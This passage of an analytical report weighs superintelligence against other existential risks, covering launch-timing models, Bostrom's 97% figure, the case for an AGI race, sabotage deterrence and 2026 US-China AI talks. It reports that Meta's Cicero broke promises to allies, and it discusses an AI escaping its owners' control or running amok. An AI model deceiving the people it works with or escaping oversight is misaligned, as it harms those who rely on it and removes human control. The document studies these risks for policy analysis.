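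The model already allows for growth creating hazards as well as paying for protection, but critics doubt that wealth would solve the problem. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, reports the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that Aschenbrenner's original model attributed risk to consumption, although technology drives the most worrying risks. The 2024 version makes technology the source of risk, which answers much of that objection. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* worries that humanity may not survive the peak in risk, particularly if it comes from AI, and notes that people can spend a larger share of their resources on safety without faster economic growth.

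The discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raises a more damaging objection, that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, however rich they become. The model cannot represent this because it has a single planner with no rivals. The evidence on whether wealth increases safety is also mixed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord points to Britain's steep fall in coal use, while his interviewers note that climate change and factory farming have got worse even as more people object to them.

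The growth argument is a good reason not to halt technology in general. It applies much less to superintelligence, because launching superintelligence would be a risk of development, and the model has no clear result for risks of that kind.

### AI that helps governments agree

The main reply to the governance view is that part of governing is intellectual work, and AI could do some of it. Bostrom relies on this reply when he suggests that superintelligence could advise on large decisions and help to avoid war. He offers no evidence for it, but there is some from forecasting and mediation.

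Researchers usually score forecasts by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, then averaging the results. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi and colleagues built a system that uses language models to search the news and forecast events. It scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on prediction websites. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that, on a different set of questions, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.081. The institute expected models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

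Narrow systems can forecast too. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Mueller and Rauh trained a statistical model on conflict records and the topics of news articles. Recent violence was an excellent predictor of more violence, but outbreaks in previously peaceful countries were much harder to predict. The news data helped most with those outbreaks.

A correct forecast may still change little. US intelligence agencies warned for months that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022. Several allied governments doubted them, and the warnings did not stop the invasion.

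The best-known test of AI mediation is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). Small groups of people in Britain wrote their views on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the group might support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. Members then criticised the top-ranked statement so that the system could revise it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the human mediators were other participants, not professionals, and nobody had to give up money, weapons or vaccines to reach agreement.

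Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, shows that a system made for one game can bargain. In 40 online games in 2022, it ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one. However, its goal was to win, and later analysis found that it had broken promises to allies. A government's AI negotiator might likewise be very good at getting its own way without making agreement more likely.

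These results come from both kinds of system, though most used general-purpose language models in narrow roles. All of them used AI far below superintelligence. They suggest that AI can help people reach agreements, but they do not show that any agreement requires a more capable system.

How much AI could help depends on why states fail to agree. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that two states may fight, even when a deal would suit both, because each hides its strength to get better terms or cannot trust the other to keep its word. AI could help with the first problem by estimating what each side would accept. It could help with the second by checking compliance, but only if governments give inspectors access. A superintelligence might also invent something that removes the dispute, such as a way to make vaccines quickly anywhere.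 This seems the most convincing way for capability to overcome a limit on governance, though people would still have to build and operate the equipment.

Weak governance is also a problem for people who want to stop short of superintelligence. Barnett and Scher call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, but accept that there may not yet be consensus that a halt is needed. Governments that have failed for more than a year to agree on how to share pathogens and vaccines would have to agree to give up a technology that many of them expect to bring wealth and military power.

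## How much AI risk the remaining hazards could justify

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model gives no clear result for a one-off danger such as launching superintelligence, but a simpler model does. It compares two kinds of risk. *Background risk* is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from everything other than the launch, and it adds up for as long as people wait. *Transition risk* is the one-off risk of the launch itself, mainly that the system is misaligned. Bostrom called them state risk and step risk in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Ord uses the term transition risk in *The Precipice*. Waiting exposes people to more background risk, but it also gives researchers time to make the launch safer.

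### Binder's model

In 2021, Binder published a minimal model of this trade-off, which Bostrom cites as earlier work on the same problem. Let λ be the yearly background risk and *p*(*t*) the chance that a launch at time *t* goes well. Humanity has to survive until the launch, and then the launch has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is

*W*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*) × *p*(*t*).

The rate of change of *W* is e^(−λ*t*) × (*p*′ − λ*p*), where *p*′ is the rate at which *p* is rising. Waiting therefore helps as long as

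*p*′/*p* > λ.

For example, suppose another year of research would raise the chance of a good launch from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the research is well worth the wait.

Now suppose that the launch risk, *q* = 1 − *p*, falls exponentially at a rate κ. Then *p*′ = κ*q*, and waiting stops helping when *q* reaches

*q*\* = λ/(λ + κ).

With λ at 0.1% a year and κ at 10% a year, *q*\* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. This value of λ roughly matches Ord's estimates, in which the hazards other than AI add up to about 9% over a century. If those estimates are right and safety research progresses at 10% a year, the other hazards could justify launching at a 1% risk of extinction, but not at a 10% risk.

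### What better defences would change

If narrow defences cut the background risk by four fifths, to 0.02% a year, the acceptable launch risk falls from 0.99% to about 0.2%, and the best launch date becomes ln(0.99/0.20)/0.1, or about 16, years later. The table assumes a launch today would carry a 20% risk.

| Background risk a year | Yearly rate at which launch risk falls | Best time to launch | Launch risk then | Overall chance of success |
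|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | In 30 years | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 0.02% | 10% | In 46 years | 0.2% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | In 79 years | 9.1% | 84.0% |
| 0.02% | 1% | In 232 years | 2.0% | 93.6% |

Most of the improvement between the first two rows comes from the defences. If people built them but still launched after 30 years, the chance of success would be 98.4%, so the extra 16 years of waiting add only half a percentage point.

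A cut of four fifths would also be hard to achieve with narrow AI alone. In Ord's table, unforeseen human-made hazards make up more than a third of the background risk. Defences that eliminated every other hazard would cut the total by about 63% and move the launch date by about 10 years. A larger cut would require safeguards such as food reserves and refuges, which work against unknown dangers.

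### What the result assumes

The model assumes a single launch whose date one careful decision-maker can choose. In the model, the launch either ends all existential risk or kills everyone. If an aligned superintelligence removed only some of the background risk, the acceptable launch risk would be lower. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than extinction and assumes that the background risk stays constant while people wait.

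That last assumption is doubtful because AI systems short of superintelligence may also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of operating the current one. A pause in development stops only the first danger.

The largest uncertainty is how quickly research makes a launch safer. If research reduces the launch risk by 10% a year, the risk halves about every seven years. Gan used judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to build a scenario in which a leading company would halve the danger from a given model every 2.9 months if it put all its computing power into safety research. Nobody has measured the true rate. If research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, keeping the monthly risk below the chosen limit would require delaying development by more than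 a year.

If safety progress stopped for good, κ would be zero and *q*\* would be 100%. Under the model, it would then be best to launch at once, however dangerous the system, because a constant background risk eventually destroys humanity anyway. But this conclusion doesn't hold if the background risk can fall towards zero. In Ord's example of a steadily falling risk, humanity has a better than 90% chance of lasting safety, so a launch with a risk of more than about 10% would be worse than never launching.

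Waiting can be worthwhile even when progress has temporarily stalled. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, twenty years without progress would reduce humanity's chance of survival by about 2%. If a breakthrough then halved the launch risk from 20% to 10%, the overall chance of success would be about 88%, compared with 80% for launching at the start. The rule based on *p*′/*p* depends only on current progress, so it would not account for the later breakthrough.

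### Why a threatened state would launch sooner

A government may care mainly about its own survival, and it can be destroyed in a war that most of humanity survives. If it puts that risk at 1% a year and κ is still 10%, it would accept a launch risk of about 9% and launch about 22 years before the best date for humanity. The rest of the world would bear most of the extra risk.

Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could sometimes increase existential risk. If the technique reduced the launch risk from 12% to 8%, this government would launch immediately, even though humanity would do better to wait. But without the technique, the government in the model would still launch about three years later, when the risk reached 9%. The technique does harm only if something would have stopped that later launch, such as an agreement between states.

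A government can also have a self-interested reason to hold back, because a failed launch would destroy it too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that pausing is a state's best response to its rival when the possible loss from a catastrophe outweighs what the state expects to gain from racing.

### Bostrom's 97%

Bostrom reaches a far higher figure in his 2026 paper because he measures success by how many years people now alive can expect to live. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without superintelligence.

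On average, people today have about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk at that level for life, average life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, and *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

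(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below about 97%.

Bostrom also considers waiting for safer systems. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, the launch risk at which waiting stops helping is

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + κ).

This resembles Binder's formula, but the numerator is the fall in the death rate from all causes. The table applies both of Bostrom's tests, with κ set to 10% a year. The last row assumes that superintelligence removes a background risk of 0.1% a year and leaves every other cause of death unchanged.

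| What a successful launch achieves | Life expectancy | Acceptable risk, now or never | Acceptable risk if people can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends ageing | 1,400 years | 97% | 19% |
| Adds 20 years of life | 60 years | 33% | 6.7% |
| Removes only the other existential hazards | 41.7 years | 4% | 0.8% |

Almost all of the 97% therefore comes from ending ageing. Defence against other existential hazards would justify an AI risk of a few percent at most, even if superintelligence eliminated them.

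The medical assumption is speculative. Bostrom repeated the figure in a November 2026 interview and called it perhaps a conservative lower bound. But IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* notes that neither the paper nor the interview offers clinical evidence for the figure.

Better asteroid tracking or pathogen screening would therefore barely affect his argument, but narrow AI that slowed ageing would make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom accepts this, saying it might make sense to launch in 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if AGI takes several decades to arrive.

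### Move fast, then pause

Bostrom's more detailed models split the wait into two phases. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, so he expects moderate progress on safety. Once they have a system capable of AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress at first, for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

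A year's delay therefore adds the most safety just after AGI becomes possible. For many of the inputs he tries, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends heavily on the expected burst of safety progress, which he makes plausible but cannot demonstrate. If near-AGI systems made biological attacks or war more likely, he would favour a shorter pause.

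He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer takes it by using up its lead over competitors, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he says any lead is currently only a few months. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive development into military or secret programmes, or become permanent.

### The people left out

Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* view in the paper, counting only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* view also counts everyone who might live in the future, which makes extinction far worse than the deaths of those now alive. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for future work. When a *Wired* interviewer pointed out that extinction would also prevent future births, he replied that he had written this paper about what would be best for people living now, according to Futurism's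 *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*.

Bostrom's earlier work shows how much difference this makes. Bostrom (2003) calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts future people, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. That figure counts only the value lost through delay. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would almost certainly not survive that long. Someone with this view should therefore still launch eventually if the background risk stays constant, but at a launch risk closer to Binder's 1% than to 97%.

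Even a modest concern for future people changes Bostrom's result. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. In his basic model, the best time to launch is after about nine years, at a risk of 32%, which gives people now alive an average of 774 more years. If they gave up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%.

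Attitudes to risk matter too. Bostrom assumes that people value each extra year of life only slightly less than the one before. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who values extra consumption much less as people get richer. In one example, the planner accepts at most about a 0.0028% risk of immediate extinction, even though AI raises economic growth to 30% a year. This model concerns wealth instead of lifespan, so its figure is not directly comparable with Bostrom's, but together they show how strongly the acceptable risk depends on what people value.

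### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people's preferences are nothing like those in Bostrom's models. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and that many also care what happens to humanity after their deaths. He argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

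Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a *motte-and-bailey*, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. Häggström fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper literally.

In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible position, not as the whole truth, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. He added that governments in practice give much more weight to living citizens than to all possible future people. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper in the way Häggström describes, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. The paper states that its analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

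These replies defend the paper as philosophy but limit its use as a guide to action. A critic can accept that governments favour living citizens and still point out that governments treat human extinction as worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

Another critic noted that the basic model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, and anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble worse, because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his basic model leaves out fairness between people. He also said that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop.

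Other critics think the paper offers a false choice between superintelligence and very little progress. They argue that ambitious medical research, including research that uses AI without letting it act on its own, could also lengthen lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said progress had been slow so far. He models what happens if death rates fall before the launch of superintelligence, but does not estimate how likely narrow AI is to lower them.

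## National security as a reason to race toward general AI

A government might want superintelligence even if stopping asteroids and pathogens didn't require it, because it fears what a rival could do with the technology. The hazard is then the rival's AI, and the proposed defence is to build a comparable system first. This argument has probably influenced governments more than concerns about natural disasters have.

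### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a co-author of the growth model and former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects that once AI can do AI research, it will compress about a decade of progress into a year or less and soon produce superintelligence, which would then speed up weapons research similarly. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with far better technology defeated one of the world's largest armies in about 100 hours of ground fighting. If superintelligence produced decades of military advances in a few years, a lead of a year or two could be just as decisive. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the loser, because new sensors could find its submarines and new defences could stop its missiles.

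Aschenbrenner wants democracies to hold the lead in AI because he fears that a dictator whose police and soldiers were machines could rule forever. He also argues that a comfortable lead makes AI safer, since a country two years ahead could spend six months on safety research without losing its lead, as a country two months ahead would. In his view, once the United States was clearly in front, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for restraint.

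Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the best chips and models, use them to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that joined. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, published *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition*, which called for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

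### What US policy documents ask for

The goals in official documents are mostly less specific than AGI. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made AI the subject of its leading recommendation in 2024. In 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* and issued an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science. The Department of Defense issued an AI strategy in January 2026.

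| Document | What it calls for | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's annual report, November 2024 | A "Manhattan Project-like" programme, with multi-year contracts for leading companies | AGI, by name |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Global technological dominance through lighter regulation, more data centres and exports to allies | AI of all kinds, with no goal of building AGI |
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | A Department of Energy platform that links supercomputers, federal data and laboratories | Scientific models and research agents |
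| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | Seven projects, including drone swarms, battle planning, simulation and wider staff access to commercial models | Many military applications, some of which use general-purpose models |

The Genesis Mission order also invokes the Manhattan Project, but it seeks advances in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The Pentagon strategy is more relevant to safety. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment and directs officials to give users the newest commercial models within 30 days of release.

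In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the word "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in communications without legal force, as VOV's *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược* explains. US officials who have used the word since then may therefore have meant AI in general, including ordinary chatbots.

AI companies helped to popularise the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Companies that want government contracts and light regulation stand to gain from this message. That is a reason to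 check the argument carefully, though it doesn't show that the argument is false.

The argument needs all of the following premises:

1. The first country to build superintelligence, or perhaps AGI, would gain a decisive advantage over the others.
2. The advantage would last long enough to matter.
3. The winner would control its system.
4. Rivals would not stop the winner before it finished.
5. Narrower military AI would not be an adequate defence.

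### How decisive a lead would be

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes two degrees of dominance. A "strategic monopoly" would cancel out a rival's nuclear weapons, for example by making the oceans transparent enough to reveal its submarines. "Subnuclear dominance" would leave those weapons in place but let one country subdue others by different means, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their infrastructure.

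A strategic monopoly would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose a rival has 100 missile launchers, and a surprise attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city. Dominance below the nuclear level is easier to imagine, but a country that lost its electricity and water to an attack might still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

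A country also has to turn a better model into usable power. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, considers how that might happen. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Stokes does not think building AGI first would automatically bring supremacy. AGI could change the balance of power through economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, accidents in which people lost control, and wider political effects.

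In *The Race to What?* (2026), the writer Stefan Bauschard asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination, and why that lead should matter more than manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. In an interview published by the RAND Corporation, *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), Matan Chorev, who directs RAND's research on global risks, expects the United States and China to find dominance harder to achieve than they hoped, because they will still depend on other countries for resources and markets.

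Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would improve manufacturing and logistics too. But factories take time to construct, and the rival would see them being built. So a decisive advantage seems possible, but much less certain than the case for racing requires.

### How long a lead would last

Estimates of the current American lead in AI vary widely. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts it at two to three months, while ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven. A columnist in Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic* thinks the lead is widening. The United States has a clearer advantage in hardware. In May 2025 it had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of AI computing power, and China had 15%, according to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*.

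Chinese developers stay close to American ones partly by following them. They can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that already work, and benefit from leaks and theft. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could do none of this. Faster American progress therefore also speeds up Chinese progress.

A short lead could still matter if AI began to improve itself. If research ran ten times faster after the leader automated it, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the earlier pace. But the follower could automate its own research six months later, or steal the leader's model sooner. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, which would give it a reason to act aggressively and its rival a reason to fear that it would.

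### Keeping control of the winning system

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. They grant the assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But a system able to defeat any foreign army could also defeat its owners if they lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to prevent that. The few people in charge of the system could also use it to overpower courts and voters at home, which would remove the reason for wanting a democracy to win.

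The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar reply to the entente strategy in an October 2024 essay. He considers the contest a suicide race, because nobody knows how to control AGI, and an uncontrolled system would be a disaster whichever country built it. In his view, even someone who fears dictatorship much more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. He proposes that each country set strict safety standards out of self-interest and keep developing powerful tools that people can control.

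The best answer to Tegmark is that a rival may build the system anyway, perhaps with less care. The choice then depends on how much racing changes each risk. Nobody has reliable figures for these risks, but hypothetical ones show how the comparison works. Suppose that if the United States held back, there would be a 20% chance of permanent rule by a foreign dictator and a 10% chance that someone lost control of AI, and that racing would cut the risk of dictatorship to 5% but raise the risk of losing control to 30%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and cannot both happen, racing raises the total risk from 30% to 35%. If racing raised the risk of losing control to only 20%, the total would fall to 25%, and racing would be the better choice.

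Some former advocates of racing have become more worried about control. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agents that attacked real systems in 2026 were far weaker than such a superintelligence.

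### Sabotage before the finish

A rival that believes superintelligence will be decisive has a strong reason to stop the leader from building it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think the leading powers are already in it. Any country that made an aggressive bid for dominance could expect others to sabotage its project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Such thinking has a precedent in the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

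*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that countries keep developing AI. Governments would compete by adopting it widely and making their own chips, while threats of sabotage would discourage any attempt at a monopoly. To keep those threats from causing a war, governments would agree on how they might escalate, let others see into their data centres, and build the data centres far from cities.

MAIM would be harder to operate than nuclear deterrence because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a government would have to decide when a rival's ordinary-looking research had become a bid for dominance. Stokes thinks AI programmes are in many ways harder to monitor than nuclear ones, because the chips, data centres and staff also have civilian uses. Bombing a data centre might not end a project, since its owner could keep copies of the model elsewhere. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era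 official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes includes missile strikes among the options Washington should study, but calls them the most dangerous.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), by two RAND researchers, also recommends resilience, so that an attack on American AI would achieve less. Frelinger and Mueller consider belief in a winner-takes-all race dangerous in itself. RAND's *AGI Rideout* (Mueller and Frelinger, 2026) explains that governments acting on fears about the future can easily misread one another.

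### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who favour racing often treat the race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a *trust dilemma*, in which both sides most want mutual restraint but each will race if it expects the other to. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
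|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Its rival races alone | 1 | 1 |

The trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, in the trust dilemma holding back scores 4*q* + (1 − *q*) on average and racing scores 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better by one point whatever the rival does.

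Verification can prevent a race in a trust dilemma because it raises each side's confidence in the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification must also come with penalties for cheating. Leaders' beliefs determine which game governments are playing. A president who expects to win and keep control of the AI will see a prisoner's dilemma, while one who expects sabotage or a runaway system will see a trust dilemma. Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding shared dangers such as misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

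### Narrow military AI and wide adoption

Much of what armies want from AI is narrow. Software can guide a drone, count aircraft in satellite images or track an incoming missile without being able to do unrelated tasks such as writing essays. A country also doesn't need to match its rival's technology to deter an attack. North Korea deters the United States with a small nuclear arsenal, even though its army is far weaker.

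Cyber defence is the hardest case for narrow AI. General-purpose models are getting better at hacking so quickly that a country relying on much older systems might be exposed. This is a reason to keep up with current models and install patches quickly, as Danzig recommends, but it does not show that anyone needs superintelligence. If a rival's superintelligence invented a way to disable nuclear forces, narrow AI might well be inadequate. So the claim that only comparable AI can defend a country is strongest if superintelligence would be decisive.

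Other critics of the race think that using AI widely matters more than having the best model. Suppose one country's AI raises productivity by 10% in the firms that use it, but those firms make up only 30% of the economy. The average gain is 3%. A rival whose AI raises productivity by only 8%, but across 60% of its economy, gains 4.8%. The Cipher Brief article argues that China may be winning the contest over adoption with cheap, freely available models. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) adds that countries have to subtract losses from accidents and misuse, so a well-prepared country could overtake the one that first built the most advanced system.

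This is a good argument about ordinary economic competition. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner's scenario, because a decisive weapon would need only one user.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

Several proposals try to avoid both an all-out race and a halt. Jim Mitre of RAND argues in *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AGI might provoke China into racing, while a moratorium might let China or another country move ahead.

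In September 2026, RAND proposed a "freedom of action" strategy, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) RAND compares seven strategies, ranging from American dominance to a verified global halt, and finds that the best one depends on facts nobody yet knows, including how close AI is to becoming too dangerous, whether people can coexist with it, whether countries can restrain themselves or suppress one another's programmes, and whether any lead can be decisive. RAND therefore recommends spending money now on measures that keep several options open, such as safety research, ways to verify agreements, better national security institutions and emergency plans. The weakness of this approach is that some options may disappear while a government waits. A halt, for example, becomes harder to enforce as more countries acquire the chips and methods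 needed to build advanced AI.

In September 2026, Amodei moved some way from his earlier position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he calls on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wants outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination between governments. But he insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would limit China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and do more to stop theft and unauthorised copying of models. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

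ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that this combination is feasible. If copying American models is worth about six months of progress to Chinese companies, and American companies hold back each new model for another six months, the Chinese companies lose about six months of models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would set the United States back more, but if the computing power behind leading models normally grew fourfold a year, a company that gave up half of its supply would fall only about six months behind, other things being equal. This forecast assumes that Chinese developers would not find good methods of their own.

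Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control, yet wants democracies to have the most advanced AI. These positions are compatible if the lead allows more time for safety, but not if companies use it to move faster. OpenAI has said that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Its *People must remain in control of the future* notes that the company paused work on its best models in September without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and calls for shared standards.

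### China's stated aims

The case for racing is stronger if China is racing too. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mainly about adoption, with targets of more than 70% use of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The country's fifteenth five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards AGI, but Stokes finds that China has no formal national goal of building it. He also notes heavy Chinese investment in robotics. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes developers competing on other kinds of progress, partly because their resources are limited.

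Chinese officials publicly favour human control and oppose American restrictions. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, the foreign ministry called for AI to remain under human control and objected to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that, after Amodei's essay appeared, the state-run *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

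The Soviet record on biological weapons suggests that these statements are only moderate evidence of what China is doing. But China's focus on adoption also appears in its spending and products, which are harder to fake than diplomatic statements. The export controls Amodei wants might make cooperation harder, since Chinese officials already see his plan as a way to keep them behind.

### Talks and agreements in late 2026

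The Chinese and American governments have begun to talk about AI while continuing to compete. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping then agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's "China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation" (September 2026).

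In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had started. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Such warnings could help prevent one of the misunderstandings that Frelinger and Mueller fear, for example if a runaway agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other.

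Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). However, VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

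On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026). No Chinese company signed. Trump had already rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

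None of these arrangements limits how capable an AI system may become. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting concerns how armed forces use AI, so either country could comply fully and still race to build superintelligence.

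## Choosing which AI to develop first

Even without an agreement to limit AI, governments and funders can influence which kinds of AI arrive first. *Differential development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed it as a response to technologies such as machine intelligence and nanotechnology. According to EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he meant it as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole, since technology can lower existential risk as well as raise it.

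The order of inventions matters even if people eventually build everything they can. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* points out that vaccines could have been invented before long sea voyages. They could then have prevented the epidemics that European ships carried to the Americas. Similarly, a large quantum computer could break most of today's encryption, so engineers are replacing it before such a computer exists.

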